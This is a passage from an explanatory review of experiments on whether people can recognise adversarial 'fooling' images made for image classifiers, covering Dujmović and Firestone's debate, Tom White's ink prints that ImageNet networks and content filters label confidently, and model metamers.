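An appendix to Dujmović et al. (2020) breaks down the "What is this?" answers by image, which shows whether a few easy images raised the average. Only the chain-link fence, which resembles a real one, got AlexNet's label from a majority of participants. For most images the answers were spread thinly over many labels. AlexNet's label was clearly ahead of the rest for only eight of the 48 images, the pattern the authors would expect from real agreement. On average, AlexNet's label ranked tenth in popularity.

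A rank of tenth out of 48 is still well above the middle. The authors explain this by suggesting that people rule labels out. Nothing in the pattern that AlexNet labels "projector" suggests a monarch butterfly, so a person can eliminate that label and choose among the rest. This would raise agreement above chance on many images even if nobody recognised a projector.

If so, agreement should fall when every label names something with the picture's obvious features. In their Experiment 1, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the 48 patterns and offered four labels for each. One pattern has a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels it "volcano". The alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a glowing orange curve. A hundred people chose among labels like these, and another hundred saw the same patterns with AlexNet's label and three others drawn at random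 from the original 48.

People chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were lookalikes. Guessing would give 25% in both cases, and the small excess with lookalikes was statistically significant. AlexNet gave each of these images its label with more than 99% confidence, with all 1,000 labels available, including the lookalikes.

This result also weakens Zhou and Firestone's second experiment. AlexNet's first choice usually leaves less than 1% of its confidence for all the other labels, so its second choice may not be the one people would find most tempting. "Pretzel" is a good rival to "bagel", but the second choice for another image might not be.

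Firestone calls the lookalike test close to double-dipping. Because the researchers see the pictures much as other people do, they could pick the labels that looked best to them and then find that other people agreed. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the result does not show what would happen with all 1,000 labels. When choosing the alternatives, they avoided labels closely related to the network's, such as "acoustic guitar" for a picture labelled "electric guitar". Including those would have made the test even harder.

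The 28.5% can also be read as a sign that people saw some resemblance between the pictures and AlexNet's labels. The researchers had picked the three alternatives for their resemblance to the picture, so a label with no resemblance should have lost to them most of the time and scored far below 25%. A score near chance therefore means that AlexNet's label did about as well as three labels chosen to fit. Each picture seems to suggest a group of objects to people, and AlexNet's label tends to belong to that group, but people don't share AlexNet's strong preference for one object in it.

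Experiment 2 tested whether people and networks agree at least about certain categories, such as tile roofs or keyboards. The evolutionary search had produced five images for each category. A hundred people picked the image that looked most like the category and the one that looked least like it. New groups then tried to label either the best or the worst images, choosing from the category and three random alternatives. They scored far above chance on the best images and clearly below chance on the worst, although the networks were equally confident about both sets. In the published replies, Dujmović and colleagues give the example of "tile roof", which 75% of participants chose for one image and about 17% for another.

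Scores below chance mean that people preferred a random label to the network's. But this experiment compared extremes, so it shows only that the search can produce an image people accept and another they reject for the same category, not how often it does. Firestone points out that he and Zhou had predicted such a mixture, and had used the images that Nguyen and colleagues displayed rather than choosing their own. Dujmović and colleagues answer that agreement on one image of a tile roof can't show that people and the network share an idea of tile roofs. They are right, and their point fits the geometric hypothesis from 2014, because a very large region for a label can contain both patterns that look like the object and patterns that don't.

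The wording of a label can affect how often people choose it. Participants in a later test rarely chose "lesser panda" for one image with a red patch in the middle. Firestone suspected that many of them didn't know the animal by that name, and predicted that they would have chosen "red panda" much more often. Dujmović and colleagues replied that if a red patch and the word "red" are enough to produce agreement with the network, this supports their view that people rely on colour.

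### Static, and the limits of eyesight

Static gives people far fewer clues than CPPN patterns do. In Zhou and Firestone's fourth experiment, participants saw eight static images at once, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and had to pick the static image that best matched the label. They were right 29% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, and beat chance on all eight images. Zhou and Firestone note that on close inspection these images often have a small object-like patch near the centre.

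Participants also improved as they went along. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people might learn to read such images with practice, but participants could also have improved by elimination. The same eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so a person who had matched a few correctly had fewer left to choose from near the end.

Dujmović and colleagues got a different result with their own static images. In Experiment 4, they started with random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, gave the target label with more than 99% confidence. Two hundred people saw three of these images at a time, along with photographs of the target, and chose the best match. Their accuracy was at chance, 33%, for both networks, and no single image did significantly better than chance.

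So people can match only some of the static to its label, perhaps partly because of the search method. The ten crops in the 2014 search could favour patches large enough to survive small shifts, while a gradient search can spread tiny adjustments over the whole image. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Experiment 4 is the clearest case in either paper of images that networks label confidently and people can't match. Firestone accepts the result and calls the experiment the paper's most interesting contribution, but he disagrees about what it means. He thinks people may fail for lack of acuity. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person sees the screen through an eye with limited resolution and sensitivity to contrast. If the pattern is too fine to see, the failure reflects the limits of eyesight, not how people recognise objects.

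Dujmović and colleagues give two arguments against acuity as the main explanation. First, the same algorithm made the patterns people could label and the ones they couldn't, and there is no obvious reason why only the second kind should depend on invisible detail. Second, networks also misclassify objects after changes anyone can see, such as an unusual pose or an odd colour. Firestone agrees that acuity can't explain the results for CPPN patterns, but maintains that it could explain those for static. Neither argument rules this out, since both concern images with plainly visible features.

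People also had trouble with the digit images. Experiment 3 used patterns evolved to fool ImageNet networks and patterns evolved to fool networks trained on handwritten digits, in both the CPPN and the static versions. Participants always chose from ten labels, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. They averaged 26% on the ImageNet images, but only 13.5% on the CPPN digit images and 10.4% on the static ones. The 13.5% may be partly due to participants' general preference for answering 0 or 1.

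These averages also cover wide differences between images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, describe a similar ten-label test in which agreement ranged from 5% to 59% across the ImageNet CPPN patterns and from about 3% to 53% across the ImageNet static images. Participants also rated their confidence, and their ratings were far below the network's 99.6%.

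Visual acuity matters more when the images are altered photographs. Zhou and Firestone's participants did well on photographs with a patch of visible noise in one corner, and the researchers who made those images had already noticed that the patch could look like a miniature of the target. But Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". The changes in such images can be too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. In an earlier experiment, people who saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds were slightly more likely to give the wrong answer that the alteration was meant to produce. Their accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points, and the researchers had built a model of the human retina into their search for alterations. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes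 the same tension in newer networks as a trade-off between the strength of an attack and its relevance to human perception.

### Images that ten networks label alike

When people fail to match one network's answer, this may only show that the network has quirks. The reviewers of the 2020 paper raised this problem and asked how well other networks would do on the same images. If two AlexNets disagreed about an image, nobody should expect people to agree with either. The authors responded with Experiment 5, the most direct test in these papers of whether people fail to recognise what networks share.

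Dujmović and colleagues started with 10,000 images that Nguyen supplied from ten runs of the 2014 evolutionary algorithm. They ran the images through ten networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and kept 20 that at least nine of the networks gave the same label. The median confidence was 92.61%. Dujmović first checked the selection by eye and removed any images that plainly showed the labelled object.

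Two hundred people each labelled all 20 images, choosing from four labels for each. For half the people, the three alternatives came at random from the other 19 images' labels. For the other half, the alternatives named other things the image resembled. For each image, twenty other people wrote down three labels each, and the researchers this time used these answers as a guide, along with their own judgment, when picking three ImageNet categories unrelated in meaning to the network's label.

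| Alternatives | Result against 25% for guessing | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Above | 1.87 | *t*(99) = 18.66 |
| Lookalike | Below | 0.31 | *t*(99) = 3.13 |

The effect size is the average's distance from 25% divided by the spread between participants. The paper plots the two averages but doesn't give their values. If the spread was similar to that in Experiment 1, the averages were roughly 50% with random alternatives and a little over 20% with lookalikes. The difference between the two groups was very large (*d* = 2.32).

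By the paper's calculation, two randomly chosen networks agreed on more than 90% of comparisons in the lookalike condition, more than in Experiment 1. Agreement between a randomly chosen network and a randomly chosen person was about 10%, similar to Experiment 1. People agreed with other people more often than with networks.

The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the test statistics. Since nearly all the networks gave the same label, a person's agreement with a random network should be close to that person's agreement with the label. An average near 10% with an effect size of 0.31 would require a spread of more than 40 percentage points between participants, which is impossible for percentages with such a low average. The test statistics suggest a figure nearer 20% and are probably more reliable.

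Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks process the images in fundamentally different ways. Their experiment shows at least that a label doesn't stand out to people just because nearly all the networks agree on it. When the alternatives share the picture's obvious features, people choose the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

But three things in the design make it hard to conclude more than this. The experiment left out images that plainly showed their objects, which are cases where networks and people agree, and the paper doesn't say how many there were. The lookalike labels also came from a stricter procedure than in Experiment 1, so if images that transfer are somewhat easier for people, better alternatives could have cancelled out the gain. And, as in Experiment 1, a score slightly below 25% means the network's label did nearly as well as labels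 based on people's own suggestions.

In the random condition, people picked the networks' label far more often than chance, even with the obvious pictures excluded. Zhou and Firestone had roughly predicted this with their "knowable noise" conjecture. It says that people will tend to judge that an image resembles the target if the image has visible noise, fools many systems, and fools systems that are about as accurate as people on ordinary pictures. The conjecture doesn't require people to prefer the networks' label to every alternative.

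Experiment 4 doesn't refute the conjecture either. Each static image was made for one network, and the paper doesn't report whether other networks gave it the same label, so the images may not meet the condition about fooling many systems. Neither paper includes a decisive test, which would need static that many networks label alike but that people can't match to that label even when the alternatives are random.

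### Naming a picture and seeing the likeness

None of these results measures how often people would give the networks' label without a list of options. The "What is this?" test comes closest in its wording, but participants chose from 48 labels, including AlexNet's. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people could easily identify the target without some idea of the options. The 20 people who wrote down labels for Experiment 5 named the pictures freely, three times each, but Dujmović and colleagues used the answers to choose alternatives and don't report how often anyone wrote the networks' label.

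A free-naming test would also be stricter for people than for networks, because a person could answer "some orange stripes" while a network has to choose one of its labels. Zhou and Firestone make the related point that people can say a cloud or a rubber duck looks like a duck without taking it for a real one, and a classifier can't express that difference. Many of the evolved patterns do look more like a bagel or a pinwheel than like a baseball, and a classifier that has to choose can only give the closest label.

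Zhou and Firestone also suggest treating the participants as a single network, by counting each person's answer as a vote and applying a softmax to the totals. A picture that led each of seven rivals by ten votes would then get a confidence of 99.97%, even if most people had voted for something else. The scale is arbitrary, since there is no particular reason for one vote to equal one unit of a logit. But the calculation shows why a network with 99% confidence and a divided group of people don't necessarily differ as much as they seem to.

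The best evidence on whether people see a likeness once they are told the label comes from the preparation for Experiment 2, in which people knew the category and chose the images that looked most and least like it. Their choices predicted how well a new group, who hadn't been told the network's label, would pick it from a list, so the likeness isn't just imagined by people who have heard the label. But the procedure ranks five images against one another, so it doesn't show whether people would find even the best one a good likeness. Researchers could test this by telling some participants the network's label and others a false one, then asking both groups how well it fits.

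Firestone's review quotes a message in which Nguyen agreed that calling the images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the 2014 paper said only that it was possible to produce such images. The phrase is wrong about the collection as a whole, since people match many of the patterns to their labels and a few depict the object. The narrower claim that some such images exist holds up better, because participants did no better than chance on the gradient-made static.

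## Tom White's ink drawings and the networks that recognise them

Tom White is an artist who teaches computational design at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. In late 2017 he began a series of prints called *The Treachery of ImageNet*, a pun on the title of René Magritte's painting *The Treachery of Images*. Each print consists of bold lines and blobs of ink and is meant to match one ImageNet label, such as "electric fan" or "cello".

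In a short workshop paper, *Shared Visual Abstractions*, White (2019) claims that networks with no part in making a drawing often give it the intended label. He also claims that people recognise the drawings, and supports this with a survey of twelve students. White showed the networks photographs of ink on paper, which is a harder test than the evolved images went through, but he reports results for very few of the drawings.

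### A search through ink strokes

White's system searches through drawings instead of pixel grids. A program draws each candidate from a list of strokes, and the search varies the strokes' position, thickness and ink colour. As a made-up example, a curved stroke might take ten numbers: two coordinates for each of three points, one for thickness and three for colour. Twenty strokes would take 200 numbers, far fewer than a grid of pixels needs. A system like this can't draw static, or anything else finer than its thinnest stroke.

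The system searches by random trial. It starts with a random combination of curved lines and blobs, then alters it repeatedly to strengthen the network's response to the chosen label (Wyse, 2019, *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*). White told a journalist that a single image can take days and that the process is "kind of tedious" (Vincent, 2018, *What algorithmic art can teach us about artificial intelligence*).

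Fooling images show how easily a search can exploit one network. Fernando, Zenkova and colleagues (2020), in *From Language Games to Drawing Games*, point to two precautions that White took against this. He required several separately trained networks to give the drawing a high score, and he varied the lighting, viewpoint and hue of the drawing during the search. One way to write the resulting goal is

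$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_t\left[\, P_c^{(i)}\big(t(D(s))\big) \right]$$

Here $s$ is the list of strokes, $D(s)$ is the drawing they make, $t$ is a random change of lighting, viewpoint or hue, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over many such changes. $P_c^{(i)}$ is the confidence of network $i$ in label $c$, and $N$ is the number of networks. The 2019 paper doesn't specify how the system combines the networks' scores, so the plain average is an assumption.

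Suppose a new stroke raises one network's confidence by 0.3 and lowers the confidence of five others by 0.1 each. A search guided by the first network alone would keep the stroke, but a search guided by the average of all six would discard it, because the average falls by about 0.03. Using an ensemble therefore tends to remove strokes that work on only one network. The changes of lighting and viewpoint tend to remove patterns that depend on exact pixel values, much as random shifts do in other inversions.

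White then made a physical print, photographed it, and gave the photograph to classifiers inside and outside the ensemble. Ink, paper, camera and lighting all alter the pixel values, so a label that stays the same in the photograph probably doesn't depend on delicate patterns. The closest thing to this test for the evolved images was the anecdote about a phone app pointed at a laptop screen.

Accounts differ on how much of a drawing White decides himself. He told VoxSpace (2018) that he chooses the number or thickness of the strokes and the algorithm places them. Vincent reports that White also sets the colours. But in *Tom White*, a profile on the website AI Artists, White attributes the colours to the networks, and the 2019 paper lists thickness and colour among the things the search varied. He may have set limits on the search, or the division of work may have changed between series. In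 every account, the search placed the strokes. Their arrangement might therefore be evidence about what the networks have learned, but the flat, bold look of the prints isn't, because it comes from White.

### The tick print

The drawing with the most detailed results aims at "tick", the small bloodsucking relative of spiders. White used an ensemble of six networks to make it and tested a photograph of the print on those six and seven held-out networks. The "tick" label scored very highly across all thirteen. (Wyse puts the number of networks in the ensemble at four, but White's own figure is more likely to be right.)

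The tick print's result is much better than the transfer rates for evolved images, but the comparison isn't fair. The rates for evolved images cover many labels and include the failures, while the tick is a single print that White chose to present. Selection alone can make agreement look high. Dujmović and colleagues, for example, had pictures that nearly all their networks labelled alike because they had selected them for that. The tick print shows that many networks can give a drawing the same label, but not how often White's method produces such a drawing.

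White also compared the print with photographs of real ticks. For each label, ImageNet has 50 validation photographs, which researchers keep out of training and use for testing. He ranked all 50 tick photographs and the photograph of the print by how strongly a network called InceptionResNetV2 identified each as a tick. The print ranked first, although White had not used this network to make it.

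This doesn't imply that the print looks more like a tick than any tick does, as the four-pixel classifier from earlier shows. Its logit for "target" was $3a - 3b + 3c - 3d$, so it responds to a left column brighter than the right one. Suppose an artist starts with white paper, where every pixel is 1, and may add one black stroke that covers a row or a column. Suppose also that a held-out classifier learned the same task with different weights and calculates $2a - 4b + 4c - 2d$.

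| Picture | Logit, first classifier | Logit, held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blank paper (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Stroke across the top (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Stroke across the bottom (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| Stroke down the left (0, 1, 0, 1) | −6 | −6 |
| Stroke down the right (1, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Typical real member (0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A search guided by the first classifier picks the stroke down the right. This drawing gets a logit of 6, the highest that either classifier can give to any picture. A photograph could equal it only if its left column were pure white and its right column pure black, and real scenes are rarely so stark. The drawing would therefore score higher than 50 photographs, or even 50,000, on the second classifier, which wasn't used to make it. The two classifiers can have different weights, as long as both give higher logits when the same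 pixels are bright and the same others are dark.

Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows that a top ranking can come from the search itself. Photographs of ticks have only the tick-like features that the animal and the camera happened to provide, while the search kept adding to such features as long as the score went up. Plain paper may also help, because a photograph of a tick often includes skin, fur or a leaf, which can raise the logits of other labels and so lower the confidence in "tick".

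The networks' training also didn't teach them to score an image lower for being a drawing. Hertzmann (2019) points out in *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* that such classifiers learn to tell photographs of one class from photographs of another, but not photographs from other pictures.

The result is informative mainly because White ranked the print among the photographs using a network held out of the ensemble. A high rank from a network in the ensemble would have shown little more than that the search had worked. But the held-out network, InceptionResNetV2, is fairly closely related to InceptionV3, one of the classifiers White says he worked with. A high rank from a network with a very different design would be stronger evidence.

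### Amplification through simplification

White explains the tick result with an idea from Scott McCloud's *Understanding Comics* (1993). McCloud describes cartooning as "amplification through simplification". A detailed portrait shows one person, but a circle with two dots and a line could be almost anyone because the cartoonist has left out what belongs to an individual.

White restates this in machine learning terms. A drawing with too many details overfits and suits only some members of the class, while one with too few underfits and suits other classes as well. A bare circle, for example, could be a face or a ball. He compares his prints with the earliest cuneiform writing, from about 3000 BC, whose signs for "head", "bird" and "ox" began as simplified pictures.

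The comparison with photographs does show amplification, in the sense that the print gets a stronger response than real examples. It doesn't show that simplification is the cause. Any drawing the system can make is also a grid of pixels, so for the networks that guide the search

$$\max_{\text{drawings}} S_c \;\leq\; \max_{\text{pixel grids}} S_c$$

Limiting the search to ink strokes therefore either lowers the best available score or, as in the four-pixel example, leaves it unchanged. On this account, the search produces the amplification, and a search through all pixel grids could produce at least as much.

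Simplification might still help a drawing transfer. With fewer numbers to adjust, a search has less room to exploit the quirks of its own ensemble, and the features it finds may be ones that other networks share. This is a reasonable guess, but the 2019 paper has no comparison to test it. White could have used the same six networks to make one tick from strokes and another from free pixels, then shown both to the other seven. A more direct test of McCloud's idea would be to remove the background and finer details from photographs of ticks step by step and see whether the networks' response rises.

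Simplifying a picture the way people do may not be enough to make a network recognise it confidently. Fernando and colleagues report, without giving figures, that ImageNet classifiers do not assign high confidences to a large collection of people's quick sketches. Those sketches leave out detail too, so if the report is right, White's drawings get high confidences because their strokes were chosen using the networks' own scores.

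The same researchers ran an experiment that fits White's reading better. They gave a drawing program a photograph from an ImageNet class and trained it to place coloured circles on a canvas, using a ResNet-50's confidence that the drawing belonged to that class as the reward. They had hoped the program would draw what was in the photograph, but it always learned to ignore the photograph and draw one general picture for the class. So a search that maximises only a label's score does tend to drop what is particular to an individual example, because the score does not depend on keeping it.

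White's cello print shows that a drawing can leave out the details of any particular cello and still include something inessential. The print has a cluster of straight parallel lines between curves, which a viewer who knows the label can see as the instrument, and a confusing shape behind them. White told Vincent that the shape is there because the training photographs often showed cellists holding their cellos. A cartoonist simplifying a cello would leave out the player. The search apparently kept the player because a person in that position helps to distinguish photographs of cellos from photographs of other things. This explanation is plausible, and it could easily be checked by covering the shape and measuring how far the "cello" score falls.

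Fernando and colleagues call the drawings "in a sense 'prototypical'" for networks trained on ImageNet. Evans uses "superstimulus", a term from research on animal behaviour for an artificial object that gets a stronger response than the natural one. Evans's term fits the four-pixel example better. The stroke down the right is far from the typical member of the class, so it is a poor prototype if a prototype is something close to the average. Like a caricature, it exaggerates whatever separates the class from the others.

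### An eye drawn from a separate set of photographs

All thirteen networks in the tick test were trained on ImageNet, so they might agree because of some regularity in that collection, as with the evolved images. Testing this would require networks trained on different photographs.

In one example, White collected more than a thousand photographs of human eyes, trained networks of several designs on them, and used these networks to make a drawing. He then gave the drawing to Google Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing which photographs it had been trained on because Google hadn't published that information. The service's labels for the drawing included "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash".

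These labels are good evidence that the drawing didn't depend on a quirk of White's own collection, and four related labels are less likely to occur by accident than one. But this is a single drawing, and eyes may be an easy subject because their dark centre and strong outline look much the same in anyone's photographs. Google's service may also have learned from cartoons and other drawings, in which case recognising an ink eye would have taken no unusual ability. White reports no test of the service on a plain human drawing of an eye, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

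White reports similar checks for other prints. In his statement in *Tom White*, he says that both Google's and Amazon's systems recognised his prints of a rabbit, a killer whale and a banana. Kate Vass Galerie's *Tom White*, a page from a gallery that exhibited his work, adds that phone photographs of the banana print can get the label "food". Neither page gives scores or lists any prints that the services failed to recognise. The gallery describes the successes as compatible with "a universal machine visual language", but a handful of prints is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

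In the 2019 paper, White compares his method with known attacks on classifiers. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target network, while a black-box attacker can only send it pictures and see its answers. White proposes a third kind, the "whiteboard attack", in which the attacker knows nothing about the target and can't query it, but has the training data. He suggests that such drawings might even work on networks that nobody has designed yet. The eye drawing comes close to a whiteboard attack and goes further in one respect, because White didn't have Google's training data either.

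### Abstract prints that content filters flagged

In 2018 White made a series called *Synthetic Abstractions*, aimed at the filters that websites use to detect pornography. Bailey (2018), in *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship*, describes two of the prints as harmless arrangements of shapes. The blogging site Tumblr, which had just banned adult content, flagged *Mustard Dream* straight away, and Amazon's service scored it 92.4% for "explicit nudity". Google, Amazon and Yahoo all gave *Pitch Dream* high scores for adult content.

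The Tumblr result means little by itself, because Bailey also reports that the site's filter was flagging all sorts of innocent pictures at the time. White made a more useful comparison by running about 20,000 screen prints from the Museum of Modern Art in New York through the filters. He told Bailey that Google's and Amazon's filters would block *Mustard Dream* before any of those prints. *Tobacco Rose*, a 1965 work by the pop artist Mel Ramos, came second. So these filters weren't just reacting to every abstract or colourful print. As with the tick, though, White compared a picture that came from a search with pictures that nobody had made to score highly.

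It is unclear whether the filters count as held-out networks. White told Bailey that the only information about what the prints should show came from a collection of training images, in this case adult ones. That suggests he trained his own networks, as he did for the eye, and that the commercial filters then classified the prints the same way. But Hertzmann describes *Pitch Dream* as strokes that White optimised to maximise the responses of pornography filters, and Vincent writes that White designed the prints for Google's algorithms to flag. If White used the commercial filters' scores to guide the search or to decide which prints to keep, their response is at least partly a result of the method and is weaker evidence of transfer.

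Le Random, a digital art collection that owns another work in the series, reports on its page *Crimson Dream* that in a check of a print, Google's filter still rated the image as "likely" adult and "very likely" racy five years after White made it. This is the closest thing to a test of his suggestion that the drawings might work on future networks. Google may well have updated its filter in those five years, but the page doesn't establish that it did.

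### Drawings that nobody counted

The 2019 paper shows ten prints: a cello, a cabbage, a hammerhead shark, an iron, a tick, a starfish, binoculars, a measuring cup, a blow dryer and a jack-o'-lantern. White writes that ImageNet networks generally recognise them, and that the networks often responded more strongly to the drawings than to real photographs. For both claims, he gives detailed results only for the tick.

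The paper doesn't report how many of ImageNet's labels White tried or how often the search failed. Some labels are probably hard to draw with a few strokes of ink. A starfish has a distinctive outline, but dog breeds differ mostly in coat and proportions, and the CPPN search had trouble with them too. The ten prints may therefore show labels that are easier to draw.

White also chose which drawings to keep, and Vincent reports that White rejects prints he doesn't find attractive. This is normal for an artist and White is open about it, but it affects what the surviving prints can show. He knows which label each drawing is for, and if he tends to like drawings in which he can see something of the object, the published prints will look more recognisable to people than the system's typical output, or less so if he prefers abstract ones. Because White selects the prints, his statement to Bailey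 that the process turns the training images into a drawing "with no human intervention" can apply only to the search itself.

A fuller study would pick perhaps 100 labels at random, run the search once for each, and test every result on the same held-out networks. It would also need two sets of comparison drawings that White's paper doesn't include. Drawings made with one network instead of six would show how much the ensemble helps, and sketches by people using the same inks and number of strokes would show whether the search does better than an ordinary artist.

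### Twelve students and four labels

White used a multiple-choice survey to test whether people could recognise the drawings. It showed four pairs, and the two drawings in each pair were made for the same ImageNet category. For each pair, White told respondents that both shapes were meant to represent a type of real object and asked whether "chicken", "tripod", "cabbage" or "starfish" matched best. Twelve students unfamiliar with the research took the survey, and all matched every pair correctly.

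Guessing can't explain this. A student who guessed separately on each question would get all four right once in $4^4 = 256$ tries. A student who realised that each label belonged to one pair would have a one in 24 chance, because there are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways to match them up. The chance that twelve such students would all succeed by guessing is $(1/24)^{12}$, which is less than one in ten thousand trillion.

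The perfect scores show that people could see something in the drawings, but it is possible that nobody recognised one of the categories. A student who used each label once and recognised three of the pairs would get the fourth right by elimination. Two unrecognised categories are much less likely, because each student would then have had to guess between two labels, and the chance of all twelve guessing correctly is 1 in 4,096.

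The number of categories is a bigger limitation than the number of students. If White's system made recognisable drawings for only half of all labels, four labels picked at random would still all be recognisable once in 16 tries. The paper also gives no sign that White picked the four at random, so he could have chosen ones he already thought were clear.

The labels were also easy to tell apart. A starfish has arms that spread from a centre, a tripod has long thin legs, and a cabbage is round and leafy. The networks had determined the ink colours as well as the strokes, so colour could have helped. As with the evolved images, a forced choice shows only that a label fits better than the other options. Replacing the alternatives to "starfish" with "pinwheel" and "daisy" would have made the test much harder.

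When people had to choose among four labels, three of them picked at random, they had chosen AlexNet's label for CPPN patterns only about half the time, whereas White's students made no mistakes. His drawings may be clearer to people, perhaps because six networks had to agree on them or because ink strokes produce outlines like those people draw. But his students also saw two drawings for each label and could use elimination, and White had chosen the classes and the drawings. The survey can't separate these causes, but showing CPPN patterns and ink drawings for the same labels to the same people would.

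White concludes that people can reliably predict the training label and that people and networks may share the visual representations behind it. The students' answers support the first claim for these four categories but provide little support for the second. A person could recognise a starfish from its arms while a network responded mainly to its colour and texture, and both would give the same answer.

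### Prints described as abstract

White's conclusion does not fit well with how he and others have presented the prints elsewhere. In *Perception Engines*, an exhibition statement, White (2023) describes images that are abstract to humans but meaningful to machines. Le Random gives the same aim for *Synthetic Abstractions*. Vincent goes further and calls the ImageNet prints optical illusions whose hidden image only computers can see. AI Art Online's *The Treachery of ImageNet*, the exhibition text for the original series, had instead described representations shared across networks "and perhaps across humans as well".

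Separating the series resolves part of the conflict. *Synthetic Abstractions* targets a category of content rather than an object with a familiar shape, and White's survey included none of it. A print in that series can look like nothing in particular to people, while the starfish in another series looks like a starfish. Opinions differ even about *Synthetic Abstractions*. Hertzmann writes that *Pitch Dream* is purely abstract and yet feels "oddly pornographic", although he knew how the filters had classified it, which may have influenced him.

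Commentators do disagree about the ImageNet prints, but mostly about how much people see in them. Evans thinks the drawings often look like their objects to people, while Hertzmann finds them barely recognisable. Nobody in this group tested their impression on other people, and each may have had different prints in mind. Wyse takes a middle position, that people can sometimes identify the label themselves, but at other times see which features might have produced it only after learning the answer. This is compatible with the students' perfect scores, because the answer was one of four words in front of them.

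## Images that match a photograph inside one network

The evolved images and White's drawings came from searches for a high score, so they show what makes a network respond strongly but reveal much less about what it ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied what networks ignore in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using a different kind of inversion. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's activations, the numbers one stage passes to the next, nearly matched those for a particular photograph. When they matched a late stage, people and other networks usually couldn't recognize the photograph's subject in the resulting image.

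The researchers call these images model metamers, borrowing a term from research on colour vision. The eye has three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if they affect all three types equally. Such lights are called metamers. Similarly, a model metamer is an image that produces the same response as a photograph at some stage of a network. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, a conference paper from 2019, had already tested metamers of a few networks on people.

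### Matching activations instead of raising a score

The search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{\lVert A(x_0) - A(x) \rVert}{\lVert A(x_0) \rVert}$$

Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $x$ is the image being adjusted, and $A$ is the full list of activations at the chosen stage. The search follows the gradient for 24,000 steps. The main experiments used no penalty or generator, because either could make the result look more natural than matching the activations requires.

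The chosen stage can be anywhere from the first layer to the logits. Information moves only forward through these networks, so two images with the same activations at one stage also have the same activations at every later stage and get the same label. Their activations at earlier stages can differ.

A network is invariant to a change in an image if its activations stay the same. Recognising objects requires some invariance, since a chair is still a chair in different lighting or from another angle. Once a stage has dropped a difference between two images, no later stage can recover it. The set of images that match a photograph therefore cannot shrink from one stage to the next.

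The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows how this differs from activation maximisation. Suppose the classifier works in two stages. The first calculates the contrast in each row, $a - b$ and $c - d$. The second adds the two contrasts and multiplies the sum by 3 to get the logit for "target". The last column of the table gives the logit from the held-out classifier, $2a - 4b + 4c - 2d$.

| Picture | Row contrasts | Logit | Logit, held-out classifier |
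|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member (0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| First-stage metamer (0.3, 0, 1, 0.9) | 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Last-stage metamer (1, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.4 and 0 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Highest-scoring picture (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 6 | 6 |

The first stage's output doesn't depend on how bright each row is, so its metamer can have a dark top row and a bright bottom row. The last stage's output also doesn't depend on which row the contrast comes from, so its metamers can differ from the typical member in more ways. The classifier gives both metamers exactly the same logit as the typical member. Activation maximisation produces an image with a much higher logit, which shows which changes raise the score but not which leave it unchanged.

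With a real network the search never reaches an exact match, so Feather and colleagues applied two checks to each metamer before using it. On each of three measures of similarity, its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than any match expected by chance, as estimated from a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same category. Very few metamers that passed the first check failed the second.

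### Sixteen categories

The researchers used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as "dog", "chair" and "airplane". Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one stage, so nobody could recognise a metamer from its original. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people identified about 89% of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

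The main test covered ten networks. Five were trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, two ResNets, and CORnet-S, whose stages correspond to areas of the primate visual system. The other five, which included two versions of CLIP and a large vision transformer, were trained on larger image datasets. Twenty-two people saw metamers from the first group, and 21 saw metamers from the second.

People recognised metamers from the early stages well, mostly because those images still looked like the photographs. Recognition fell at later stages, and at the latest ones it was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. The gap in recognition between people and the network that produced the metamers was statistically significant for all ten networks. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them had no reliable pattern. If the metamers of dogs had looked a little like bears, for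 example, people should have repeatedly answered "bear".

People did worse here than in most of the tests with evolved images, even though having only 16 categories to choose from makes the task fairly easy, as Feather and colleagues point out.

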